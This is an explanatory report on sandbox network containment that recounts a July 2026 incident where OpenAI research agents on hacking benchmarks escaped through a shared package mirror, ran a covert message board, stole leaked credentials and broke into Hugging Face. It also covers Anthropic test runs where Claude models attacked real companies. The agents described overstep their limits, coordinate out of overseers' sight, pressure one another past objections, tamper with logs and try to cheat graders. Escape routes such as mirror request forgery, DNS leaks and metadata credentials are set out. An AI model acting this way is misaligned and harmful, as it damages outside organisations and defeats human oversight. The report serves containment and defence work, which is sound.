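In the July incident, deleting the sandboxes where OpenAI's agents started would have left their base on Modal and their messages on the package mirror. It also wouldn't have cancelled the Hugging Face credentials they had found.

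Disposable sandboxes make retrying easy, which can repeat an agent's effects on outside systems. For example, a sandbox may crash after its agent sends an invoice but before the agent records sending it. The platform then starts another sandbox from the same image, where nothing shows that the invoice went out, so the agent sends it again. DeepSeek's older method of replaying a command log avoided this kind of repetition.

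The service that sends the invoice can also prevent duplicates by refusing a second request with the same identifier. The identifier then has to stay the same across attempts, so the caller should create it outside the sandbox and pass it to each new sandbox.

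## What can a sandbox still reach from inside?

An agent can send an invoice only if something connects its sandbox to the service that issues invoices. Most agents need some egress, which is traffic that leaves the sandbox. The Sphinx agent needs packages from PyPI, and a hosted coding agent needs to push its changes to GitHub. Each connection may be reasonable by itself, but an agent may also be able to use the connections that the service at the other end has.

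### Paths through shared services

One way to check what a sandbox can reach is to draw the platform as a directed graph. Each point is a machine or service, and an arrow from A to B means that A can send data to B or make B do something. A sandbox is isolated from a destination only if no path of arrows leads from the sandbox to that destination, even through other services.

Suppose a platform runs 1,000 sandboxes. Its firewall blocks every connection between them and every direct connection to the internet. All 1,000 can read from and write to one package mirror, and the mirror can fetch packages from the internet. Someone who inspected the firewall rules would find no link between any two sandboxes. But an agent in one sandbox can leave a file on the mirror, and an agent in any other can read it. The number of pairs that can exchange data this way is

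1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500.

Each sandbox can also reach the internet indirectly, through the mirror. This gives an agent little if the mirror fetches only named packages from PyPI, but if an agent can make the mirror contact any address, all 1,000 sandboxes have internet access. Security engineers call this attack server-side request forgery, because the server sends a request that the attacker couldn't send directly.

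The two problems need separate fixes. Making the mirror read-only for the sandboxes stops them from passing data to each other through it, except by faint signals such as which packages it has recently stored. Stopping the mirror from fetching anything on request removes the path to the internet. A separate program can still copy new packages to the mirror on a schedule, but agents then can't get a package that hasn't been copied.

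Splitting the mirror would link fewer sandboxes to each other, but every sandbox would still have a path to the internet through the mirror it uses. Ten mirrors that serve 100 sandboxes each would link 10 × 4,950 = 49,500 pairs, about a tenth as many as one mirror serving all 1,000.

OpenAI's research platform resembled this example. OpenAI had given its agents a shared credential for Artifactory, its package mirror, and the mirror's configuration let them leave files for one another without exploiting any vulnerability. Reaching the internet was harder, because OpenAI had given the mirror internet access only for downloading packages. On 9 July, OpenAI's outbound controls blocked an agent that tried to reach the internet directly. The agent then got out by exploiting the mirror.

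An operator can look for both kinds of problem by drawing the graph twice. The first drawing shows what each service allows as currently configured. The second assumes that an agent has taken over a service and can use all of that service's connections. The operator has to repeat the second drawing for every service a sandbox can contact.

A sandbox can still reach services that belong to the task itself. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs. The agent found a flaw that let it write files to the environment where the hidden copy was stored, then obtained the program and copied it into its answer. It received a high reward without needing internet access.

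The graph can also change while agents are working. An agent that finds a password gains an arrow to whatever the password opens, even if nobody changes a firewall rule.

### Ways to limit egress

The strictest setting gives the sandbox no network. The agent can still work, because the platform doesn't need a network to send it commands. On DSec, the host reaches a container through a local socket and a virtual machine through vsock, a similar channel between a host and its guests. The Sphinx agent could work this way if its image already contained every package it needed, but an agent that installs its own tools would need a network.

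The next option is an allowlist, which names the permitted destinations and blocks everything else. Huang and colleagues describe how DSec applies a separate allowlist to each sandbox. The training system specifies which domains or mirrors a task may use, as in the Sphinx request that allows PyPI but not NPM. DSec attaches a small filter program to the sandbox's traffic using eBPF, a Linux feature for running programs inside the kernel. The filter compares the traffic's IP address, port and protocol with the list and rejects anything that doesn't match. DSec can change the list during a task, so it could allow PyPI while the agent sets up its environment and block it before the repair begins.

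This kind of filter checks where traffic goes but not what the agent requests. Huang and colleagues found agents using permitted services to look for existing solutions. Some scanned ports and services to find mirrors they could reach. Others got code from GitHub through Go module proxies, which supply packages for the Go programming language. Blocking GitHub's addresses doesn't stop an agent from getting the same code through a permitted service.

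Agents also installed newer releases of packages. In the Sphinx task, a later release on PyPI would probably contain the fix, and the agent could copy the changed lines from it. The address, port and protocol would all be on the allowlist. A mirror could prevent this by offering only releases from before the bug report, but each task would then need its own cut-off date.

A package mirror outage can distort training scores, as a kernel crash can. DeepSeek therefore runs several copies of its mirrors behind one shared address, and its network redirects traffic within seconds when a copy fails. Each copy needs the same restrictions, since an agent may be connected to any of them.

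Some tasks need web pages as well as packages. OpenAI ran a service called WebCache that let some sandboxes get internet content under central controls. In May, agents with access to WebCache found six Hugging Face user tokens that had leaked onto the public internet. According to OpenAI, they used the tokens to send write requests through WebCache, created a repository, set up a small web proxy on Hugging Face's application-hosting service, and sent a Google search through it. A service for getting web content had thus let the agents publish a program that could contact sites for them. OpenAI has no evidence linking this episode to the July intrusion.

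Refusing uploads would have stopped those agents, but a cache that fetches live pages can leak data even without uploads. An agent can put a 40-character key into a web address it requests, and whoever runs the site will see it. A cache that offers only pages saved earlier prevents this, but it limits the agent to what somebody chose to save.

Domain-name lookups can leak data in much the same way. When a program looks up a name, it asks a server called a resolver. If the resolver doesn't know the answer, it forwards the question, which eventually reaches a server run by the domain's owner. The owner sees the full name and chooses the reply. A name can be up to 253 characters long, which is plenty of room for a stolen key. This path stays open if an operator blocks all web traffic but lets the resolver answer any question. The resolver should answer only for approved names and refuse to forward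 the rest.

A program on a cloud machine can also request information about the machine from a metadata service, and the reply may include temporary credentials for other parts of the cloud. The request goes to a special local address and doesn't pass through a firewall at the edge of the network, so the operator has to block it on the machine itself.

In July, OpenAI's agents collected credentials of this kind from Hugging Face's machines. One agent used them to read information about the machine it was on, but Hugging Face's system blocked its requests for wider listings and stored secrets because the credentials had narrow permissions. The agents reached much more with other credentials they had.

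### OpenAI's new network design

On 20 July, OpenAI began by blocking all outbound traffic from the sandboxes in its research environment. It also blocked their access to Artifactory, and later removed Artifactory from that environment. It deleted the private links to WebCache and prevented anyone from creating new internet-facing load balancers, which accept traffic and distribute it among machines inside a network. On 19 July, agents had used cloud credentials they obtained to create public load balancers, which may have exposed some of OpenAI's internal systems to outside traffic.

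In OpenAI's permanent design, the sandbox and the cluster around it have separate layers of network control, each limiting which internal and external destinations an agent can reach. Gateways and independent firewalls enforce these limits, and further controls are meant to stop a compromised service from changing them. OpenAI monitors the permitted connections for intrusions, data theft and unusual traffic volumes.

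OpenAI does not allow high-risk sandboxes to reach the internet directly or through another service, which it calls "transitive" access. The one exception is a cached internet service, which they can use only when a workflow needs it. Other research jobs can get live pages through that service if OpenAI approves the case. OpenAI's stated aim is that taking over a single sandbox or supporting service should not be enough to reach the internet.

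Two layers are much better than one if their faults are independent. If each layer has a 1% chance of containing a hole that an agent can find, the chance that both do is 0.01%, or one in 10,000. But a single fault could also open both layers, such as a stolen administrator's credential that controls both sets of rules. If the chance of such a fault is 0.1%, the total risk is about 0.11%, eleven times as high. OpenAI's effort to keep agents from changing the network rules may therefore matter as much as the second layer.

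The layers also offer little protection against a service that both of them allow. In July, a second firewall would not have helped if it also let the sandboxes use Artifactory and let Artifactory contact any address. OpenAI is therefore also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that sandboxes can still reach. At the end of August, it was slowly resuming some research under the new controls, while other work waited for upgrades.

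### Where to keep the harness and the keys

An agent with root access may be able to read any key in its sandbox, including the harness's keys. The harness may need a key to call the model, and the agent's commands may need others, for example to push code to GitHub. The table compares three places to keep these keys.

| Arrangement | What the agent might read | What it could misuse |
|---|---|---|
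| Harness and keys inside the sandbox | All the keys, and the harness's memory | Every key, until someone cancels it |
| Harness outside, keys for commands inside | The keys for commands | Those keys, until someone cancels them |
| Harness outside, a proxy adds the keys | No keys | Requests that the proxy approves, while the sandbox runs |

Commercial platforms commonly keep the harness in the same microVM as the agent's tools. This lets the harness work with files directly and lets the platform pause the whole session at once, but the agent might read the harness's keys or change its program.

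DeepSeek's current design also keeps the harness in the agent's sandbox. A separate container, which Huang and colleagues call the worker container, manages the run. The agent's commands don't run in that container, so an operator can keep keys there, which could help with security.

When DeepSeek's harness still ran in the training job, the agent couldn't read the harness's memory from inside its sandbox. But the harness had to process output from untrusted code while running alongside the training system and the service that ran the model, so a flaw in how it handled that output might have exposed both. Putting the harness on a separate machine would avoid this problem, but operators would then have another machine to run and protect.

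A credential proxy can protect the keys that the agent's commands need, which moving the harness doesn't do. To push a change to GitHub, the agent sends the request to the proxy without a key. The proxy checks that the operator has approved the destination, the repository and the type of request. It then adds the key and forwards the request. GitHub's reply returns through the proxy, and the key never enters the sandbox. A proxy can supply the model key in the same way, so the harness can stay in the sandbox if the operator prefers.

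The proxy has to run outside the sandbox. The *Tide* system of Wu and colleagues includes a program called Anchor that forwards the harness's requests to the model, but Anchor is designed to save memory and runs inside the microVM. An agent with root access might be able to read a key kept there.

Keeping keys out of the sandbox shortens the time in which someone can misuse them. If a key works for 30 days and the sandbox lasts 17.4 minutes, DeepSeek's median, that time shrinks by a factor of about 2,500.

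Suppose the proxy lets an agent query a customer database, and each query returns 100 records. At ten queries a second, a misled agent could still copy more than a million records in the 17 minutes before the platform deletes its sandbox, without seeing the database password. The operator can limit how many queries the agent makes or how many records they return. For GitHub, the proxy might let the agent push code only to new branches in one repository, so that a person reviews the code before anyone uses it. These limits reduce the damage, but the proxy still can't determine whether an approved request serves the task.

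A proxy is also a shared service, so it needs a place in the graph. If it holds keys for many sandboxes, an agent that takes it over gets all of them. A poorly designed proxy might even leak them to an agent that hasn't taken it over. OpenAI lists "bearer reflection" among the ways its agents captured credentials, which presumably means getting a server to send back a credential it had received. A proxy should therefore add each key only to requests for one fixed destination, and remove the key from any reply that contains it.

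Giving each sandbox its own credential is safer than sharing one. When many sandboxes share a credential, as OpenAI's did for Artifactory, the operator can't easily tell which sandbox made a request or cut off one without cutting off the rest. But removing a shared credential achieves little if the service also accepts anonymous requests. After OpenAI removed the one in its new research jobs in early July, the agents rebuilt their improvised message board with requests that needed no credential, according to OpenAI's timeline of the incident.

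### Test agents that reached real systems

OpenAI's agents had to break through a network control, but other sandboxes lacked one. After OpenAI disclosed the July incident, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests for agents that had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 runs, a Claude model got onto the internet and broke into real systems belonging to three organisations.

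All six involved test environments from Irregular, an outside company that builds and helps run such tests. Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to get a flag from a fictional target. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access. The test machines did have access, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

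In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had a fictional target whose name matched a real company's web domain. The model had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company on the internet and attacked that instead. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, but this didn't make it stop. A resolver limited to the exercise's own names would probably have prevented the mix-up. A target name ending in ".test", which internet standards reserve for testing, might also have prevented it, but would have made the scenario less realistic.

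In another run, Claude Mythos 5 found instructions telling a fictional company's staff to install a Python package that didn't exist. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, after considerable effort to get the email address it needed for an account. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's malware scanner, where the model obtained credentials and used them to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real. It then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was in 2026. If the sandbox could only have reached a download-only mirror, the model could not have published the package.

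In the remaining run, an unreleased research model couldn't reach its target and scanned about 9,000 others. It broke into one company's application, then stopped after identifying the machine as unrelated to the exercise.

With only six such runs among 141,006, a reviewer who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one. A short program that tried to contact an outside address from each environment would have found the open path before the tests began, whichever company was responsible for closing it. Anthropic lists checking all internet paths in advance among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. The two organisations it had reached by the time of its report had not noticed the intrusions.

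In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* quotes a later Anthropic statement that adds two alignment problems to the explanation, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Anthropic has also acknowledged that its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. The later view fits the evidence better, because the open network path explains how the models reached real companies but not why Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that one of them was real.

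Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a test. The model took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet, which the institute reported on 4 August. According to eSecurity Planet, the institute said it had found no resulting harm and that the model never escaped its sandbox. No network boundary failed, but a filter that permits a website doesn't control what an agent does there.

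Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly halted its internal tests. By the end of August, it was preparing to resume testing with changes to containment and monitoring and new rules for outside testers. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic also reassigned 150 product engineers to work mainly on security.

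### When the network makes a task impossible

Cutting off the internet can make a task impossible without anyone noticing. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave one of its agents an impossible task, which was to complete a spreadsheet from files on Google Drive in a sandbox with no internet access. After a long search for a solution, the agent tried and failed to reach the internet through the package mirror. Four days later, another agent that was missing a protein database file left a note on the mirror asking other agents for it.

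OpenAI found that the models involved in the July incident were especially likely to probe their surroundings when a tool or connection they expected wasn't working. Training sometimes rewarded them for this. One agent had to set a particular time on a social media post, but the interface had no setting for it. The agent discovered that its browser had root access, used it to change the time, and received a positive reward. A model that learns from such cases may try to get around the next blocked connection.

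Even a low rate of broken tasks matters on a large platform. If network rules made the task impossible in one of every 1,000 of DSec's 3 million daily sandboxes, 3,000 agents a day would have a reason to look for another way out.

Loosening the rules doesn't reliably fix this. On 13 May, an agent that did have internet access through WebCache needed the same kind of missing file and couldn't find it in public sources. Internet access hadn't made the task solvable, but it had given the agent a Hugging Face user's publicly exposed token, which the agent used to keep looking.

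Putting the missing file in the image is usually better. To find out what is missing, the operator can run a known solution under the agent's network rules, and repair or drop the task if the solution fails. This check isn't possible for tasks like the hardest ones in ExploitGym, which may have no solution. For those, the operator must either lose some measurements or accept more risk. Losing measurements seems clearly preferable when testing whether a strong model can break into systems.

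An agent also needs an acceptable way to give up. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. However, an agent could earn this reward by calling a difficult task impossible. Developers could measure how often this happens by mixing in tasks they know to be solvable. Before releasing a model, Anthropic now tests it on a capture-the-flag exercise that is deliberately misconfigured to have no solution within the permitted scope.

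## What happened when OpenAI's agents left their sandboxes in July 2026?

When OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, its agents had no acceptable way to give up on tasks that might be impossible. Each ExploitGym task required an agent to break into one program through one specified vulnerability, and the instructions warned that any other method would fail. By 11 July, hundreds of these agents were attacking Hugging Face.

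### The intended design

OpenAI gave every run its own container, with a terminal, Python and a way to install packages. The program under attack ran in a separate container. OpenAI controlled the network separately from the containers, and the agents had no direct access to the internet. The agents got software from Artifactory, the package mirror, and until early July many of OpenAI's research jobs shared a credential for it.

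The agents also ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, which left the containers, the network rules and the mirror to confine them. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests to measure the most the models could do. It also left out the product system prompt, with its instruction to stay within bounds, and the second model that reviews risky commands.

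Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on several models. About 95% of those involved in the attack ran on the unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to customers. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, among other skills.

OpenAI hasn't published exactly how many agents it launched, so the share that used the message board is uncertain. The roughly 1,200 agents on the board would be about 6% of the total if OpenAI launched 20,000, or 1.3% if it launched 90,000.

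### How the agents got out

The table gives the main stages, based on OpenAI's technical report, and the general weakness behind each.

| Date | What the agents did | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first note for other agents on the mirror | Sandboxes could write to a service they shared |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the mirror | The mirror would contact outside addresses on request |
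| 26 June | Became administrators of the mirror | It had a flaw in how it renewed access tokens |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | The rebuilt mirror had other flaws and let anonymous users create folders |
| 9 July | Took over a customer's application on Modal | The application didn't require a login |
| 10 July | Found 14 working Hugging Face credentials | The credentials were in a public dataset |
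| 11 July | Ran commands on a Hugging Face server | Hugging Face's software for processing datasets could execute code hidden in them |
| 11–12 July | Spread to several clusters | Credentials on one server opened other systems |
| 12–13 July | Joined Hugging Face's private network and copied source code | The keys were stored where the agents could reach them |

In June, the agents created administrator accounts on the mirror that would outlast any single run, and from 29 June they ran their own code on it. OpenAI's staff noticed some of this activity, but the tests continued until the mirror failed on 4 July.

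The rebuilt mirror came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. The rebuild erased the agents' messages. Their first three recorded attempts to reach outside addresses failed, but at 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuild, agents reached a public bug-tracking site. The earliest runs in Wijk and colleagues' collection had started only about three hours before that.

The research model's training may help explain how quickly this happened. OpenAI had trained it while the earlier board and the route to the internet existed. The rebuild deleted the old messages but didn't change what the model had learned. OpenAI found that training had sometimes reinforced the use of improvised channels, which probably made agents in July more likely to think of a message board.

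### How a folder became a message board

On the rebuilt mirror, agents wrote messages as folder names. An agent could create a folder with only the minimal access used for installing packages, and other agents could read the list of names.

OpenAI dates the new board to 16:01 on 8 July, while Wijk and colleagues date its first message to about 23:00. The two times probably mark different events. The agent that started the board, PHASEONE10841, first discovered it could create folders and tested what it could do with them. About seven hours later, after deciding its task was impossible, it asked for help in the name of a folder it created. Some other agents had already been exchanging messages elsewhere on the mirror, but this board became much more popular. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

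Agents could also pass work to each other. PHASEONE[big], which went on to organise many of the others, found the board the next morning. It had the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget, so PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of findings and let it take over the research. Most of the board's 1.2 million entries were pieces of files like this one, because a folder name is too short to hold a whole file. Wijk and colleagues reassembled the pieces into about 6,000 files and counted about 63,000 separate messages.

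The agents improved the board as they used it. When the main list grew too long, some created folders to use as personal mailboxes, and others copied them. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, agents began signing important messages cryptographically. At least 19 published keys for this. The signatures could show that two messages came from the same author, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

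OpenAI had not designed any of this cooperation. Some agents called themselves a "swarm" or "collective", but they also overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan and went ahead when none replied.

### Why unsolvable tasks mattered so much

The 198 ExploitGym tasks that no model had solved made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The other 700 tasks accounted for only 7%. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

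(93 / 198) / (7 / 700) ≈ 47.

Agents on hard tasks also work longer and have more time to find the board, so this doesn't prove that impossibility caused the difference. OpenAI found that participation rose with the amount of reasoning it allowed an agent, and some of these reasoning budgets were far larger than any in its products. But the two explanations are connected, because an agent that solves its task has no reason to keep working.

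ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the specified vulnerability, according to Wijk and colleagues. That is more than the 22% of tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved. The two figures may count different things, or models may have passed some tasks without using that vulnerability. An agent that can't succeed with the specified vulnerability may look for other versions of the program or for published instructions, and both searches lead it to the package mirror.

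The agents mistakenly believed that the grader would reject a calculated flag, which made matters worse. If they had submitted their flags, OpenAI would have had inflated scores, but the agents would have had less reason to go further. OpenAI says that none of their work on getting around the grader improved their scores.

The mistake also affects how to interpret the attack's motive. According to Hugging Face's July timeline, which Schneier quotes, the agents thought Hugging Face might host reference solutions, and the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat the test. Wijk and colleagues agree that the agents were trying to cheat but think they were mainly looking for clues about the grader. Many agents already believed their tasks had no legitimate solution to steal. PHASEONE[big] also hoped that Hugging Face's servers supplied the ExploitGym programs, so that agents could replace them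 with easier versions. The agents it sent to look found no such connection.

### The sandbox that became a launch point

On 9 July, an agent searching for ExploitGym solutions found an application that a customer was running on Modal to run CyberGym, a similar benchmark with many of the same tasks. The agent took control of the sandbox where the application ran code, then looked for answers from somebody else's test. It found nothing useful, but it now controlled a computer outside OpenAI's network.

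The mirror could relay only certain kinds of requests, while the Modal sandbox could run whole programs and send back their results. The sandbox was also useful because Hugging Face had rejected some requests from OpenAI's servers as coming from bots. Agents used it to test credentials, transfer files and contact other services.

On 12 July, an agent used the Modal sandbox to download a private 731 MB CyberGym file from Hugging Face. That evening, another agent used the mirror, which was meant to deliver software packages, to bring the stolen file into an OpenAI sandbox without direct internet access. Later that night, agents connected the Modal sandbox to Hugging Face's private network, which gave them access to source code that Hugging Face had shielded from the public internet.

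Modal says its isolation held. Its chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters that a customer had published an endpoint that let anyone on the internet run code in its sandboxes (Willison, 2026). OpenAI's report supports this account. The agents gained full control inside the customer's container, but OpenAI found no compromise of the platform around it.

The barrier therefore protected Modal and its other customers, but not Hugging Face. Sandboxes exist to run untrusted code, and this one ran code for anybody who found it. A stronger kernel barrier wouldn't have helped, but a login requirement or limits on which outside addresses the sandbox could contact might have.

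The incident involved other outside services besides Modal. OpenAI (2026) lists four accounts, each on a different service, that agents entered with leaked credentials. The agents used one account as a relay and staging point and another to store data, and they only read from the other two. They also used public text-sharing and screenshot websites without breaking into them.

### From one server to several clusters

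The credentials that agents found on 10 July belonged to ordinary Hugging Face users. They let agents upload datasets but gave no direct access to the company's servers. Early on 11 July, agents got past this limit with a dataset that made a server reveal its own files. Hundreds of agents switched to this attack once the method was on the board.

An agent first ran a command on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 that day. By midnight, agents had gained root access to one of the underlying machines. They had also taken a secret belonging to the tool that managed access to the company's clusters, and used it to list about 54 destinations. They got administrator-level access to inspect the contents of one cluster. Early on 12 July, agents started their own containers in two connected clusters, and at least one container had access to the machine it ran on. In under 13 hours, the agents had gone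 from running code on one worker to holding administrative and host-level access across several clusters.

Over the whole intrusion, agents downloaded four private code repositories and ran code on 41 of the workers that processed datasets. They collected credentials for Hugging Face's databases, cloud accounts and internal messaging system. On 13 July, an agent proposed a change to one of the private repositories, which made an automated build run the agent's code. Hugging Face never merged the change into its product.

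The attack spread quickly partly because the compromised workers held credentials for more valuable systems. These workers handled files from the public, so an attack on one of them was foreseeable. If all of their credentials had been as limited as their cloud credentials, more of the attack might have stayed confined to the workers.

### The attacker Hugging Face thought it saw

On 16 July, Hugging Face described an autonomous agent framework working across "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes". The company said the attacker used public services to send commands. Hugging Face didn't yet know where the agents had come from, or whether the attacker was using a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or a freely downloadable one.

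Hugging Face's main point was right, since no person directed the intrusion. Wijk and colleagues found that nearly all the agents had started with ExploitGym tasks. Hugging Face had also noticed that the framework resembled one for security research, which fits because ExploitGym is a cybersecurity benchmark. Its remark about public services was accurate too, since agents had stored commands and results in a public Hugging Face dataset.

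There was no single operator, although the word "attacker" suggested one. Roughly 700 agents with separate tasks had joined an effort that grew out of the board. Hugging Face's later timeline, as quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, still described "an autonomous AI agent" driven by a combination of models. Many agents sharing the same tools and credentials could easily have looked like one to Hugging Face.

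"Short-lived" was also misleading, because many of OpenAI's agents ran for days. The phrase may describe sandboxes that Hugging Face saw on Modal, where agents could start new commands through the exposed application. The first notice also placed the intrusion over a weekend. The deepest part of the attack did fall on Saturday 11 and Sunday 12 July, but the methods had been developing on OpenAI's mirror since May. Breached.company says the final reports corrected both the idea of a single agent and the idea of a single weekend.

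OpenAI and Hugging Face did not know at first that they were investigating the same event. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found credentials in its own investigation, asked Hugging Face to cancel them, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

OpenAI also had to revise its account. On 21 July, it described a "highly isolated environment" and said that the models had moved through its research network until they reached a machine with internet access. The August report shows that agents could reach the internet by making the mirror send requests for them, so the environment was much less isolated than OpenAI had believed.

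### What caused the failure?

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a rare combination of impossible tasks, great persistence, and messages that drew agents away from their goals. It accepts that its security controls needed strengthening. Wijk and colleagues also emphasise the impossible tasks and the agents' tendency to help one another. They didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards, its security or the model's training, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded those questions.

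The combination may have been less unusual than OpenAI suggests. Its timeline shows that agents left notes and reached the internet in May, during unrelated training jobs. Researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least that month. The attack on Hugging Face was exceptional in scale, but much of the behaviour behind it was not new.

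Weak containers contributed little to the Hugging Face intrusion. Agents first reached the internet on 8 July, a day before any agent is known to have gained control of the virtual machine around its container. One agent that had gained this control still had to go through the mirror to reach the internet. The virtual machines that OpenAI now requires would not have blocked that route.

On 19 July, agents attacked OpenAI's own research systems. They used a recently published Linux kernel flaw to get from one of Artifactory's containers to its host machine, and eventually gained administrator access to a research cluster. Giving that container its own kernel could have blocked this route. OpenAI says these later actions played no part in the Hugging Face attack.

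The shared mirror was the central failure of containment. It connected agents that should have worked alone to each other and to the internet. Removing either connection would have made the attack much harder, although agents might have found another service to use, as some had already reached Hugging Face through WebCache in May. According to Breached.company, the mirror's developer, JFrog, warned that even a leftover upload credential can give agents a shared memory, though in July the agents managed without any credential.

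The lack of product safeguards also contributed to the incident, but OpenAI couldn't have turned them all on without its classifiers flagging ExploitGym itself as unsafe. The product prompt and harness are more promising because they can discourage attacks on other systems while still allowing the assigned one. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the prompt and harness could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack out-of-scope infrastructure.

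Even a large reduction in bad behaviour can leave a serious risk when an operator launches tens of thousands of agents. If a hundredfold reduction had applied directly to the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack, seven would still have joined. The effect could have been larger, because agents recruited one another and seven would have had fewer partners. But one agent was enough to start the board, and one found the credentials that made the attack possible.

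The open route didn't force any agent to take it, so the models' choices still need explaining. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and found that more than 90% joined in. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help their peers. One agent paused because its instructions didn't cover attacking Hugging Face, and another told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. An agent that ignored such messages would have been safer even on the same network.

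Dubach argues that explanations based only on the model are weak, because its tools, permissions and security controls also affect what happens. SANS Internet Storm Center draws mostly familiar lessons, such as isolating whatever runs code and limiting what machine credentials can do. The details of the attack support these lessons, since several stages relied on an exposed password, an open application or a credential with too much access.

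Other critics objected to how OpenAI explained itself. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, security researcher Marcus Hutchins called its first statement a publicity announcement ahead of an admission of fault. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more detail. The next day, Hugging Face chief executive Clement Delangue called for "radical transparency" and $100 million of computing for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

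OpenAI's August report gave much of the detail people had asked for, and letting outsiders read more than 1,000 transcripts went further than a company statement could. But the outside investigation was narrow in scope, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published version. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues warn that the model sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, so the published account may make those agents seem better intentioned or better coordinated than they were.

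### What disposability changed

Disposable containers didn't stop the attack, partly because the runs lasted so long. PHASEONE10841 posted its first message seven hours after creating its first folder. A one-hour limit would have ended that run before it started the board, although other agents were already exchanging messages by then. The limit would also have prevented OpenAI from measuring what its models could do with several days to work.

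Containers sometimes reset during a run, which returned an agent to an earlier state and erased its recent memory. The messages it had posted to the board stayed on the mirror, so it or another agent could still read what it had learned. Some agents set up automatic notices to track the resets, aiming to use the resets to erase evidence of cheating.

Many of the runs stopped at once at about 01:30 on 12 July, but the attack continued. Wijk and colleagues don't know why the runs stopped, but they suspect that something outside the agents' control ended them. All 11 of the attack's main coordinators were gone by early that morning, and activity on the board fell. The remaining agents still had the stolen credentials, the Modal sandbox and access to Hugging Face's servers. More than 21 hours after the runs stopped, they connected to Hugging Face's private network, and then they copied its source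 code. The intrusion ended on 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off access to its systems and contacted Modal to close the agents' sandbox.

Starting on 9 July, agents also stored a tampered image on the mirror under the name of a trusted CyberGym image. Any new test container that started from it would have run the agents' code automatically, but OpenAI found no evidence that any did.

On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found key material and code that earlier agents had also left in the mirror's storage. They used these to regain administrator access, although Hugging Face had shut out the earlier agents six days before.

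## How can activity across thousands of sandboxes be traced and stopped?

An investigator who wanted to know which agent had left the key material on OpenAI's mirror would probably have found that agent's sandbox gone.

On an ordinary server, investigators can examine the disk, the running programs and the login history. Deleting a sandbox removes all of these along with any malware. DeepSeek's sandboxes have a median lifetime of 17.4 minutes, so if an alert takes an hour to reach somebody, most sandboxes like these will already be gone.

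Different sandboxes can also use the same network address. If a platform reuses an address two minutes after deleting a sandbox, about 74 sandboxes could hold it in one day. A logged address then identifies a sandbox only if the log also records the exact time. Hugging Face had a similar problem with the agents' base on Modal. According to ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), each new sandbox there started with a new identity and a random hostname.

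Activity that would stand out on one machine is easy to miss when it is spread across many sandboxes. Suppose a monitoring tool raises an alert when a sandbox contacts more than 20 internal addresses in an hour. A thousand sandboxes that contact nine each could cover 9,000 addresses without triggering an alert. SANS reports that the early probing of Hugging Face looked like this, with each probe too minor to escalate. Counting contacts by task or by credential would help, but only if the platform records which sandboxes share a task or credential.

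### Records to keep outside the sandbox

An investigator who starts with one suspicious network request needs a chain of records leading back to the model that caused it.

| Record | Who keeps it | What it connects |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Training or evaluation system | Model version, task and run number |
| Sandbox | Control plane | Run number, sandbox, host, network address, start and end times |
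| Commands | Gateway outside the sandbox | Sandbox, command and time |
| Credentials | Identity service or credential proxy | Credential, the sandbox that received it, and expiry date |
| Network requests | Host, firewall or shared service | Address, credential, destination, time and size |

With shared credentials or anonymous requests, the address and time are the only link, so the machines' clocks have to agree.

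Agents may also tamper with records they can reach. Wijk and colleagues found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, although OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors rely on. A platform like DeepSeek's can log commands at the gateway that carries them, where an agent with root access to its sandbox can't edit the log.

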